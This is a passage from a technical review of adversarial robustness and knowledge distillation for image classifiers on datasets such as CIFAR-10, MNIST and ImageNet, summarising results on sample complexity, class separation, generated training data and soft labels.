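| Many examples needed | A robust classifier exists, but finding it takes a large training set | Yes |
| Faint features | The details that best separate the classes are smaller than the budget | Only if stronger features also separate the classes |

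Without an attacker, the distance between classes doesn't affect the best possible accuracy. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, point out that a reversible change to the images doesn't affect the best possible clean accuracy, because a classifier could begin by undoing the change. Such a change can still affect the best possible robust accuracy.

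In one of their examples, every pixel value is random between 0 and 1. If an image has 3,072 values and its class depends on whether the first one exceeds 0.5, an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can change the answer on only about 6% of images. If the class depends on the average of all the values, small changes to each value add up, and the attacker succeeds on at least 92%. Both rules give perfect clean accuracy.

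Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in 10 classes, shows the same split with real images. Ding and colleagues used an edge detector to turn the pictures into black-and-white outlines, and trained networks on both versions with the perturbation budget of 0.3 used for MNIST.

| | Fashion-MNIST | Outlines only |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 92.7% | 88.3% |
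| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 81.2% | 87.2% |
| Robust accuracy, adversarial training | 65.3% | 86.6% |

The outlines contain less information, so they are harder to classify without an attack. Under attack, accuracy on them is 21 points higher, and adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by only about one point instead of more than eleven.

### Why robust learning can need more examples

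In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it classified nearly all the training images correctly but only 47% of the test images. On MNIST, both figures were around 90%. The gap on CIFAR-10 led them to ask how many examples a robust classifier needs, which they studied using two simple models of data.

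In the Gaussian model, each of two classes is a bell-shaped cloud of points with $d$ coordinates:

$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\,\theta^*,\,\sigma^2 I),\qquad y=\pm1,\qquad \|\theta^*\|_2=\sqrt d.$$

Each coordinate of the class mean is about 1 in size, and the noise $\sigma$ can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. At that noise level, any single coordinate is nearly useless for predicting the class. But a classifier that combines all $d$ coordinates needs only one training example $(x, y)$ to classify new points with at most 1% error. It sets $w=yx$ and predicts the sign of $w\cdot x'$ for each new point $x'$.

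An attack that follows the signs of the weights lowers the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. If $w$ is the average of $n$ examples, its noise is about $\sigma/\sqrt n$ per coordinate. While that noise dominates, the attack lowers the score by roughly $\epsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$. The score itself averages $d$, so the classifier survives only if

$$n\gtrsim\epsilon^2\sigma^2\approx\epsilon^2\sqrt d.$$

For example, with 10,000 coordinates, noise of 5, a budget of 0.25 and one training example, the score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so errors are rare without an attack. The attack lowers the score by about 10,200, and the classifier does no better than chance. With four training examples, the attack lowers the score by only about 5,400, and the robust error falls well below 1%. The number of examples needed grows with $\sqrt d$, so a hundred times as many coordinates would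 require ten times as many examples.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, robust accuracy stays near 50%. The attacker doesn't need to know the classifier. When examples are scarce, the best estimate of the class mean is small in every coordinate, so the attacker can subtract it without exceeding the budget. The two classes then look the same to anyone who has seen only the training data.

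In their Bernoulli model, by contrast, every coordinate is either −1 or 1, like a black or white pixel, and matches the class pattern slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for clean accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of −1 and 1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs only one example to be robust as well.

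Rounding should also work on MNIST, because its digits are nearly black and white. Adding a rounding layer to the network greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robust learning on that dataset. With perturbations limited to 0.1, the layer alone brought the network close to the best robust accuracy known in 2018. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. A defence tested only on MNIST may therefore owe much of its success to the dataset's nearly black-and-white pixels.

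### A case that needs exponentially many examples

A factor of $\sqrt d$ is small compared with the worst case. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs data on which learning a robust classifier is infeasible, even though learning an accurate one is trivial.

The construction needs only 23 coordinates for a training set of 50,000 examples. The first 22 are −1 or 1 at random, and a fixed table assigns a random class to each of their 4.2 million combinations. The last coordinate is tiny, and its sign gives the class.

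A classifier that reads the last coordinate is always right unless an attacker sets that coordinate to zero. It then needs the table, but 50,000 examples reveal at most 1.2% of the entries. Its predictions for the rest are guesses, so its robust accuracy averages below 51%. A classifier that contained the whole table would be perfectly robust, but each additional coordinate doubles the number of examples required.

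Similar images in real datasets tend to belong to the same class, unlike images with random labels, which is why networks can learn from 50,000 of them. Prach and Lampert therefore also measured how robustness depends on the size of real training sets. They used networks whose output can never change by more than their input does, which gives a guaranteed minimum for robust accuracy without running an attack. They allowed perturbations up to an ℓ2 distance of 36/255, or about 0.14.

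On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified robust accuracy. Training ran for more epochs on the smaller sets, so that every run used the same amount of computation. The CIFAR-100 curve was almost flat at first, near chance, and the MNIST curve levelled off near the top. Together, the three look like parts of a single S-shaped curve, on which extra data helps most in the middle.

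If each doubling of the training data adds five points of robustness, a tenfold cut in CIFAR-10's training set would lower robustness by about 17 points. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class, and Lee and Chung's TRADES networks were 24 points less robust there than on CIFAR-10. Having fewer images per class could therefore account for a good part of that gap. This estimate is rough because the two papers measure robustness differently and a network also learns from the images of other classes.

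Prach and Lampert's networks could fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly but failed on new ones, so network size was not the obstacle. Collecting enough data to cover the space is not feasible, since Prach and Lampert estimate that it would take at least $10^{31}$ images before a typical test image had a neighbour within an ℓ2 distance of about 1.

### Faint features in CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert's construction works because the easiest clue is also the faintest. To see whether CIFAR-10 has such clues, they split its images into principal components (directions ranked by how much the images vary along them) and trained networks on subsets of the components.

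| Components kept | Share of variance | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The 2,560 components with the least variance account for only 2% of the total, yet an ordinary network reaches 85% accuracy from them alone. A robust network gains nothing from them because an attacker can overwrite them. Prach and Lampert conclude that CIFAR-10 partly resembles their construction.

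The second row weakens that conclusion. An ordinary network can use the faint components, but removing them lowers ordinary accuracy by only three points and certified robust accuracy by one. They therefore can't explain why robust accuracy stops at 61% when clean accuracy reaches 91% on the same components. The need for more examples is probably the better explanation for most of that gap.

### Common datasets leave room for robust classifiers

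Dai and colleagues' bounds indicate that the classes in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart for robust classification. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues had reached the same conclusion for four datasets by measuring the ℓ∞ distance between the closest images of different classes.

| Dataset | Budget | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training images | Training distance ÷ twice the budget |
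|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

Some of these budgets are unusually small. At the more common 0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 for ImageNet, the values in the last column would be 1.2 and 5.7, so the classes would still be far enough apart. Yang and colleagues had to set aside a handful of images. In SVHN, they set aside three of 73,257 images, two copies of one picture with different labels and one very noisy example. Outright label overlap is therefore very rare.

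They also proved that separation is enough for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose that images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and let $\mathcal X^{(i)}$ be the set of all possible images of class $i$. Define

$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal X^{(i)}\big),$$

and choose the class with the smallest value. For an image of class $y$, $f_y$ is 0 and every other value is at least 2. A perturbation smaller than $r$ changes each value by less than 1, so $f_y$ stays below 1, the others stay above 1, and the answer doesn't change.

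Constructing this classifier requires every possible image of every class, and a training set contains only a few of them, so the proof is compatible with the results on sample size. A robust classifier also exists in Schmidt and colleagues' Bernoulli model and in Prach and Lampert's construction, and the question is what it takes to find it. Yang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that generalisation is a problem. Adversarial training and TRADES left large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap for TRADES and improved its test results.

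### Changing the images and keeping the task

Comparisons between datasets change the pictures and the labels together. Ding and colleagues changed only the pictures. They made CIFAR-10 more like MNIST by pushing each pixel value $x$ towards black or white:

$$\hat x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}.$$

At $p=2$ nothing changes, while at $p=8$ a value of 0.6 becomes 0.83. Blurring the edges of the digits also made MNIST more like CIFAR-10. New networks were then trained and tested on each version.

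| Version | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, less saturated ($p=1$) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original ($p=2$) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, $p=4$ | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, $p=8$ | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| MNIST, black and white only | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
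| MNIST, strongest blur | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises by 45 points from $p=1$ to $p=8$, while ordinary clean accuracy barely changes. The classes, the number of images and the resolution stay the same, so they cannot explain the rise, and differences of this size between datasets need not come from them either. When Ding and colleagues lightened or darkened CIFAR-10, robust accuracy again varied far more than ordinary clean accuracy.

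The distance between classes does not by itself explain why saturation affects robust accuracy. Saturation may move images apart, much as higher contrast does, so Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of the original and black-and-white MNIST digits until the average distance between classes matched that of the blurred digits. Robust accuracy still differed. At the smallest of three distances, it was 89.6% for the blurred digits, 94.9% for the originals and 98.5% for the black-and-white ones.

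The Bernoulli model may explain the last figure. After shrinking, the black-and-white digits still contain only two values, about 0.1 and 0.9. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot push either past the midpoint, so rounding still recovers the digit. Blurred digits have many values in between, and rounding changes them unpredictably.

Adding training images improved robust accuracy more on some versions of the datasets than on others. On most of the MNIST versions, it stopped improving at 27,000 images, while on the CIFAR-10 versions it was still rising when all the available images were used.

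### Changing the task and keeping the images

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, varied the task while keeping the same kind of image. They blended each MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 picture in equal parts, then trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object. For each task, they trained 20 networks of each of three architectures and attacked them at budgets from 0 to 0.3.

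Under attack, the networks kept a larger share of their clean accuracy on the digit task, except for some trained for only one epoch. The label a network has to predict therefore affects its robustness even when the images stay the same. Networks for blended digits were also less robust than networks for plain MNIST, and Kunhardt and colleagues attribute this to the image distribution. But blending halves the digit's contrast, which alone would make the same attack more damaging.

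This experiment, like the early ones on class count, used ordinary training and a weak attack (FGSM), so it can't show whether a defence helps more on one task than the other.

Terzi, Susto and Chaudhari (2019), in *Directional Adversarial Training for Cost Sensitive Deep Learning Classification Applications*, used adversarial training on two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, cat and dog, and airplane and horse. The two tasks have the same number of images at the same resolution, but adversarial training reduced clean accuracy far more for cats and dogs. When Terzi and colleagues made the classes unequal in size, the cat–dog network learned nothing and stayed at 50% error.

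Across whole datasets, adversarial training also changed the pattern of errors most between classes that are close together. The correlation between this change and class distance was −0.88 on MNIST, −0.65 on CIFAR-10, −0.35 on CIFAR-100 and −0.22 on Tiny-ImageNet. The correlation may weaken because of how distance was measured. Terzi and colleagues computed it from the pixels for MNIST, but for the other datasets they took it from WordNet, a database of word meanings in which birds and airplanes are far apart although they look alike.

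### Gains from generated training images

If robust learning lacks examples, adding more should help. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added images from a diffusion model to TRADES training on four datasets. They mixed real and generated images in each batch and kept the number of images per epoch the same.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy without generated images | With 1 million | Points gained | Share of errors removed |
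|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.37% | 63.35% | 8.98 | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.86% | 35.65% | 6.79 | 9.5% |
| SVHN | 56.83% | 61.85% | 5.02 | 11.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 21.56% | 23.40% | 1.84 | 2.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, generator trained on ImageNet | 21.56% | 31.30% | 9.74 | 12.4% |

Only the CIFAR-10 row compares two runs from the same experiment. The other baselines come from earlier papers, and the one for CIFAR-100 used a slightly deeper network and a different training method. The gains there could easily be off by a point or two.

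SVHN and CIFAR-10 start within three points of each other in robust accuracy, although SVHN's closest classes are less than half as far apart as CIFAR-10's. The smallest distance between classes is therefore a poor predictor of robust accuracy, as long as the classes are separated.

The two Tiny-ImageNet rows both use a million generated images and the same architecture, but the gain is five times as large when the generator was trained on ImageNet, the far larger collection from which Tiny-ImageNet was drawn. A generator trained on Tiny-ImageNet alone can only recombine what that dataset's 100,000 images contain. Having few images per class can't fully explain the small gain, since CIFAR-100 also has 500 per class and gained almost seven points.

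Lee and Chung's Tiny-ImageNet teacher has exactly the robust accuracy shown in the last row, 31.30%, so it was almost certainly this network. If so, the teacher behind the eight-point gain from distillation on Tiny-ImageNet had learned indirectly from ImageNet photographs, while the TRADES baseline was trained only on Tiny-ImageNet. Part of the gain may therefore come from the data rather than from distillation.

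Generated images also prevent robust overfitting, so their measured gain depends on when training stops. Without generated images, the robust accuracy of Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 54.37% at its best checkpoint to 45.29% at the end of training. With a million of them, it ended at 63.50%. The gain is nine points at the best checkpoint and 18 at the last.

| Generated images, CIFAR-10 | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
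|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The curve is nearly flat beyond half a million images, but this reflects the length of training and the size of the network. Training the same architecture six times as long on 20 million images, in larger batches, raised the result to 67.31%, and a larger network with 50 million images reached 70.69%. Image quality also matters. When Wang and colleagues cut the number of steps the diffusion model takes to produce an image from 20 to 5, the images became noticeably less like real ones by the usual statistical measure, and training on a million of them gave only 57.78%.

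Later work uses the same diffusion models during classifier training as well as to generate images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* aligns the classifier's internal representations with the diffusion model's. The paper reports consistent improvements on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including in CIFAR-10 runs that already use 50 million generated images.

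### The images that a network confidently assigns to a class

Most possible images are not pictures of anything. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied how networks classify such images. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% probability.

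To sample it, they start from random noise and change the pixels step by step until the network is confident enough. They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in, using the participation ratio

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal component. If the samples vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

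For real CIFAR-10 images of one class, the ratio is about 10. For a WideResNet with ordinary training, it is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region that spreads in nearly every direction passes close to every image, so an attacker only ever needs to make a small change. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250, that were further from random starting points. In the most robust networks, a few samples from the lowest-dimensional classes looked like horses, dogs or deer. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

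The correlation has other possible causes. Robust networks are less confident, giving only 60–70% probability to typical test images that they classify correctly, so a threshold of 90% selects more extreme images from them than from ordinary networks. The sampling method also matters. An ordinary network becomes confident after tiny changes, so its samples stay close to the random noise they started from, which varies in every direction. Dimension and distance may therefore both partly measure how far the search moved from its starting point. Several of the most robust networks also trained on millions of generated images, which could affect both quantities.

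Salvatore and colleagues suggest that generated images help by pulling these regions closer to the real data. Nobody has yet tested this by training a network to reduce the dimension directly. The measure also depends more on the network than on the dataset. Real images of one class have a ratio of about 10 in CIFAR-10 and about 20 in ImageNet, while the ratio ranges from 250 to 3,060 among networks trained for the same CIFAR-10 task.

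## Ordinary distillation, class count and dataset size

Ordinary distillation uses only clean images, so its gains show what a teacher adds without adversarial attacks. Students gain more points on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, mostly because they start further behind their teachers on CIFAR-100. How much data the student has relative to its teacher seems to matter more than the number of classes, although a common argument holds that a teacher adds more when there are more classes.

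### Bits in a label and values in an output

A hard label picks one class out of $C$, which takes $\log_2 C$ bits. A soft label contains $C$ probabilities that add up to 1, so $C-1$ of them can vary freely. *Subclass Distillation* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2020) concludes that the information in the labels grows with the logarithm of the class count, while the information about how the teacher generalises grows in proportion to the class count.

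| Classes | Bits in a hard label | Free values in a soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 9 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 999 |

Going from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 doubles the number of bits in a hard label but multiplies the number of free values in a teacher's soft label by eleven, from 9 to 99. If those values are useful, distillation should help more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and still more on ImageNet.

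The argument depends on the temperature, because the wrong classes barely affect training at low temperatures. Müller and colleagues therefore limit the claim to students that match the teacher's raw scores or train at a high temperature.

The two columns also have different units. A free value can carry many bits or almost none. For example, if a teacher's scores for 100 dog breeds rise and fall together, they give the student little more information than one score would. And the student gains only from information it would not have learned from the images and labels alone.

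### Invented subclasses

If having few outputs limits distillation, giving the teacher more of them should help even on a task with two classes. Müller and colleagues had the teacher divide each class into subclasses. With $c$ classes and $s$ subclasses in each, the teacher produces $c\times s$ probabilities, and the probability of class $j$ is the sum over its subclasses:

$$P(j\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{s}P_{j,k}(x).$$

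The training labels constrain only these sums, so the teacher could put every image of a class into the same subclass. An extra loss term prevents this by pushing the outputs for different images apart. The student then learns to match all $c\times s$ probabilities.

To test the method, Müller and colleagues merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into two, one containing airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer and the other containing the remaining five. The teacher, a 20-layer ResNet, was trained only on the two-class labels, but its ten subclasses matched the original classes on 64.6% of images on average, compared with 20% for guessing at random within the correct group. The student was AlexNet, an older and less accurate design.

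| Training of the student | Accuracy on the two-class task |
|---|---|
| Two-class labels only | 89.1% |
| Ordinary distillation | 90.1% |
| Subclass distillation | 91.4% |
| The ten original labels, no teacher | 91.3% |

Subclasses more than doubled the gain from distillation, from 1.0 to 2.3 points. But in the last row, training on ten hard labels without a teacher did just as well. Much of the benefit may therefore come from finer labels rather than from the continuous values in soft labels. Müller and colleagues estimated that the best teacher's choice of subclass, ignoring the exact probabilities, supplied 0.94 bits per image beyond the single bit in the label, which is compatible with this explanation.

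They did not report ordinary distillation with all ten classes on the same two networks. That would have tested their argument most directly, because the number of outputs would have changed while the images stayed the same.

Subclass distillation also helped on other two-class tasks. In separating the digits 0–4 from 5–9, the student's error fell from 1.57% with labels to 1.23% with ordinary distillation and 0.93% with subclasses. In telling men from women in photographs of celebrities, the errors were 2.05%, 1.83% and 1.70%, though the last difference is about as large as the variation between runs. On a very large set of advertising data with no known subclasses, both kinds of distillation reached 71.6% accuracy, and subclasses improved the result only when the student had a tenth of the data.

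Sajedi and Plataniotis (2021), in *On the Efficiency of Subclass Knowledge Distillation in Classification Tasks*, instead used real subclasses from clinicians' annotations of colorectal polyps. With subclass distillation, the student's F1 score (a combination of the share of true cases found and the share of positive predictions that are correct) on this two-class task was 85.05%, which was 1.49 points above ordinary distillation and 2.14 above training without a teacher. The student also trained directly on the subclass labels, so here too the gain combines the effects of finer labels and distillation.

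### Large gains with two classes

Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024) found in *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* that the gain from distillation can be large even with two classes. Each soft label then has only one free value, so by the class-count argument, the gain should be small. They trained tiny networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using a teacher with 512 neurons in its hidden layer. In an easier version of the task, they left out 1, 4, 7 and 9, which are easily confused.

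| Neurons in the student | Six digits, hard labels | Soft labels | Gain | Ten digits, hard labels | Soft labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 97.19% | 97.67% | 0.48 | 95.77% | 96.58% | 0.81 |
| 6 | 96.84% | 97.26% | 0.42 | 95.33% | 96.00% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 93.04% | 95.83% | 2.79 | 88.84% | 95.62% | 6.78 |

One free value can help this much because the student can learn from it how clear-cut each image is. A sloppy 4 that could pass for a 9 has the same hard label as a perfect 4, whereas a teacher might give them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99 of being a 4.

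Every row has the same number of outputs, yet the gain ranges from under half a point to almost seven. It is largest for the smallest student on the harder task. The harder task also comes with more training images, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the larger gain. (The paper gives no spread between runs for these figures, so the differences of a few tenths of a point may be chance.)

Mandal and colleagues also derived how many neurons are enough for a two-layer student to reach an average training error of $\epsilon$. Let $\gamma$ be the margin, a measure of how cleanly the two classes separate. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers are

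$$m_{\text{soft}}\sim\frac{1}{\gamma^{2}\epsilon},\qquad m_{\text{hard}}\sim\frac{1}{\gamma^{4}}.$$

With a margin of 0.05 and a target error of 5%, the formulas give 8,000 neurons for soft labels and 160,000 for hard ones. With an easy margin of 0.5, they give 80 and 16, and the advantage of soft labels disappears. Both formulas give a number of neurons that is sufficient but not always necessary, so hard-label training may well need fewer. The proof also assumes an idealised, infinitely wide teacher and covers only the training images. Mandal and colleagues also tested larger networks on CIFAR-10's cats and dogs, and soft labels again helped more when they added noise to make the images harder to classify.

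This provides a rival explanation for the pattern Müller and colleagues reported, but it doesn't refute them, since they never claimed that distillation fails with two classes. Datasets with many classes tend to be harder, and a small student then falls further short of its teacher, so it may gain more from distillation for reasons unrelated to the number of outputs.

### How the gain depends on the amount of data

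In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied how much data the student gets. They trained one teacher on a full training set, then trained pairs of students on a fraction of it. The students in each pair had the same architecture and settings, but one learned from the labels and the other from the teacher's outputs. The researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

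The CIFAR-100 experiments used the real images, while the CIFAR-10 experiments used CIFAR10-5m, a collection of about six million images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10. The teacher trained on 60,000 of these images, so the students could train on more data than the teacher had seen.

The table shows accuracy on clean images. The share of the gap closed is the gain divided by the accuracy gap between the student and a network trained on labels with all the data. That network differs from the teacher only in its random starting weights.

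| Student's share of the data | CIFAR-100, labels only | Points gained | Gap closed | CIFAR10-5m, labels only | Points gained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 9.8 | 16% | 56.9% | 4.7 | 17% |
| 10% | 35.4% | 25.5 | 65% | 74.2% | 6.0 | 54% |
| 20% | 53.2% | 16.7 | 79% | 78.8% | 4.8 | 73% |
| 40% | 65.7% | 8.8 | 100% | 82.4% | 3.3 | 106% |
| 100% | 74.4% | 2.1 | – | 85.4% | 1.5 | – |

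On CIFAR-100, the gain from distillation is twelve times as large with 10% of the training data as with all of it. The gain is smaller at 2% than at 10%, because the student has only about ten images per class and stays far behind the teacher even with distillation.

With a tenth of the data, the gain in points is four times as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. But the students close fairly similar shares of the gap on the two datasets, and almost identical shares with 2% of the data. Most of the difference in points therefore comes from how far the label-trained students lag behind, and the 99 free values can explain little of it. With all the data, distillation removes a smaller share of the errors on CIFAR-100 (8%) than on CIFAR-10 (11%). The comparison is imperfect because Lanzillotta and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100 but only 30 on CIFAR10-5m, with settings they had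 not tuned.

ImageNet does not continue the trend either. It has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100, but its largest gain was smaller, at about 15 points compared with 25.

The content of the soft labels matters. Lanzillotta and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which moves some probability from the correct class to all the others equally. Smoothing changed accuracy by less than one point in every row of the table. Replacing the teacher's probabilities with its single top answer reduced the gain, and higher temperatures increased it when data was scarce. Students therefore seem to learn from which wrong classes the teacher gives more probability, as Müller and colleagues assumed, but the benefit doesn't grow in proportion to the number of classes.

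A student trained on 10% of CIFAR-100 differs from a student trained on a small dataset because its teacher was also trained on the other 90%. When the teacher had the same architecture, distillation lost its advantage once the student had about as much data as the teacher, and students with more data than the teacher did better on labels alone. When a ResNet-18 learned from a teacher with only 150,000 parameters, training on labels alone matched distillation at about 70% of the teacher's data.

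Most benchmark comparisons train teacher and student on the same images, as in the last row of the table, where the gain is about two points. We should expect a larger gain when the teacher was also trained on extra data, as Lee and Chung's Tiny-ImageNet teacher probably was.

Lanzillotta and colleagues also distilled from teachers pretrained on a much larger image collection, retraining only the last layer for each new dataset. Three of these datasets have almost the same number of classes:

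| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Labels only | Distillation | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 102 | 1,020 | 35.8% | 41.4% | 5.5 |
| Caltech | 101 | 7,810 | 71.6% | 74.0% | 2.3 |
| Food | 101 | 75,750 | 81.8% | 75.1% | −6.8 |

The gain from distillation falls as the number of images rises, and class count can't be the reason. On Food, the teacher was only 70.8% accurate, so a student with plenty of data had little to learn from it. But a weak teacher can still help. On a dataset of 196 kinds of car, distillation from a teacher with 55.0% accuracy raised the student's accuracy to 73.8%, compared with 70.2% when trained on labels.

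### Larger teachers

A more accurate teacher can produce a less accurate student, even though its soft labels should in principle be better. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, kept the student fixed and enlarged the teacher. On CIFAR-10, a small WideResNet reached 91.2% accuracy without a teacher. A teacher three times as wide raised this to 92.3%, while a more accurate teacher eight times as wide raised it only to 92.0%.

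On ImageNet, every teacher they tried made a ResNet-18 slightly worse than the 69.8% it reached with labels alone:

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student, distilled throughout | Student, distillation stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 69.4% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 69.2% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 69.1% | 70.7% |

This result is evidence against the class-count argument, which predicts the largest benefit on this dataset. Raising the temperature from 4 to 20 still left the student half a point to a point below one trained on labels, so a low temperature doesn't explain the shortfall.

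Cho and Hariharan's explanation is that a small student lacks the capacity to imitate a large teacher. On CIFAR-10, the student disagreed with its teacher on 6.3% of test images when the teacher was three times as wide, and on 7.0% when eight times as wide. Their ImageNet evidence is less clear. They compared the distillation loss for different teachers, but that loss also depends on how spread out each teacher's probabilities are, and it was highest for the smallest teacher when distillation continued throughout training.

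They dropped the teacher partway through training and finished on labels alone, which turned the losses into gains of about one point (last column). Stopping the teacher's own training early also helped. With a ResNet-50 teacher trained for only 35 epochs, the student reached 71.0%, even though this teacher was three points less accurate than the fully trained one. Distilling a large teacher into a medium-sized network, and then that network into a small student, did not help.

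### Where the results agree and conflict

Mandal and colleagues found the largest gain where the student was smallest relative to its teacher, while Cho and Hariharan found that too large a teacher reduces the gain. The two results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. A smaller student has a lower baseline and so more room to improve, whereas a larger teacher doesn't change the baseline but gives the student a more complicated function to copy.

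How dataset size affects the measured benefit of plain distillation depends on the baseline. Zhiwei Hao and colleagues argued in 2023 that small datasets make plain distillation look weaker than it is. They compared it with more elaborate variants, whose lead shrank on larger datasets with stronger data augmentation. Lanzillotta and colleagues compared it with training on labels and found that it helps most when the student has little data. Both findings can hold, because plain distillation can catch up with the variants as the data grows even while its lead over training on labels shrinks.

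The accuracy losses that Cho and Hariharan reported on ImageNet remain hard to reconcile with the other results. Lanzillotta and colleagues saw large gains there, but they gave their students at most 30% of the images, so the two papers did not test the same conditions. Stopping early remedied Cho and Hariharan's losses, which suggests that the losses came from how the student was trained rather than from ImageNet itself. Hao and colleagues' argument also supports this explanation.

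### Soft labels and robustness in dataset distillation

Much of the success of dataset distillation also comes from soft labels. In *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024) paired a teacher's soft labels with randomly chosen real images instead of synthetic ones. With ten images per class on ImageNet, this gave 23.9% accuracy, against 3.9% with hard labels and 21.3% for a leading method with synthetic images. On the smaller CIFAR datasets, also at ten per class, the best method with synthetic images beat the random real images by 23 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, but it trailed them by 3 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

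Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *BEARD*, attacked networks trained on such sets at a budget of 8/255. Their index combines how often attacks fail with how long they take. For one standard method under targeted attacks, it changed as follows:

| Images per class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 29.9 |
| 10 | 25.7 | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| 50 | 22.4 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
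| Full dataset | 24.9 | 18.2 | 26.4 |

More images per class usually lowered the index on the two CIFAR datasets, but made little difference on Tiny-ImageNet. There are exceptions, especially under untargeted attacks. *DD-RobustBench* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2024) also reports that, at a budget of 2/255, networks trained on distilled sets are generally more robust than those trained on the originals, and smaller sets often do better than larger ones.

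The *BEARD* index can overstate the robustness of poor classifiers. It counts an attack as successful only if the network had classified the image correctly, so if a network is right on 20% of images, attacks can succeed on at most 20%. When Zhou and colleagues added adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the full dataset scored highest under untargeted attacks, at 41.3 compared with 33.1 to 39.1 for the distilled sets.

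## Why adversarial distillation helps on one dataset and hurts on another

The choice of teacher can matter as much as the choice of dataset, as the three CIFAR-10 teachers suggested. Lee and Chung compared 15 CIFAR-10 teachers, using RSLAD to train the same ResNet-18 student with each. The most robust teacher, with 73.71% robust accuracy, produced a student with 44.07%. One of the least robust, with 56.94%, produced the best student of the 15, with 52.21%. (Over three random seeds, the most robust teacher's students averaged 44.42%, the figure used in earlier comparisons.) Explaining RSLAD's losses on CIFAR-10 therefore requires knowing what makes a teacher good.

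### How the methods build the attack and the target

Adversarial distillation methods differ in which quantity the attack on the student is designed to increase and which of the teacher's outputs the student is then trained to match. The table leaves out the optional terms for clean images.

| Method | The attack increases | The student then matches |
|---|---|---|
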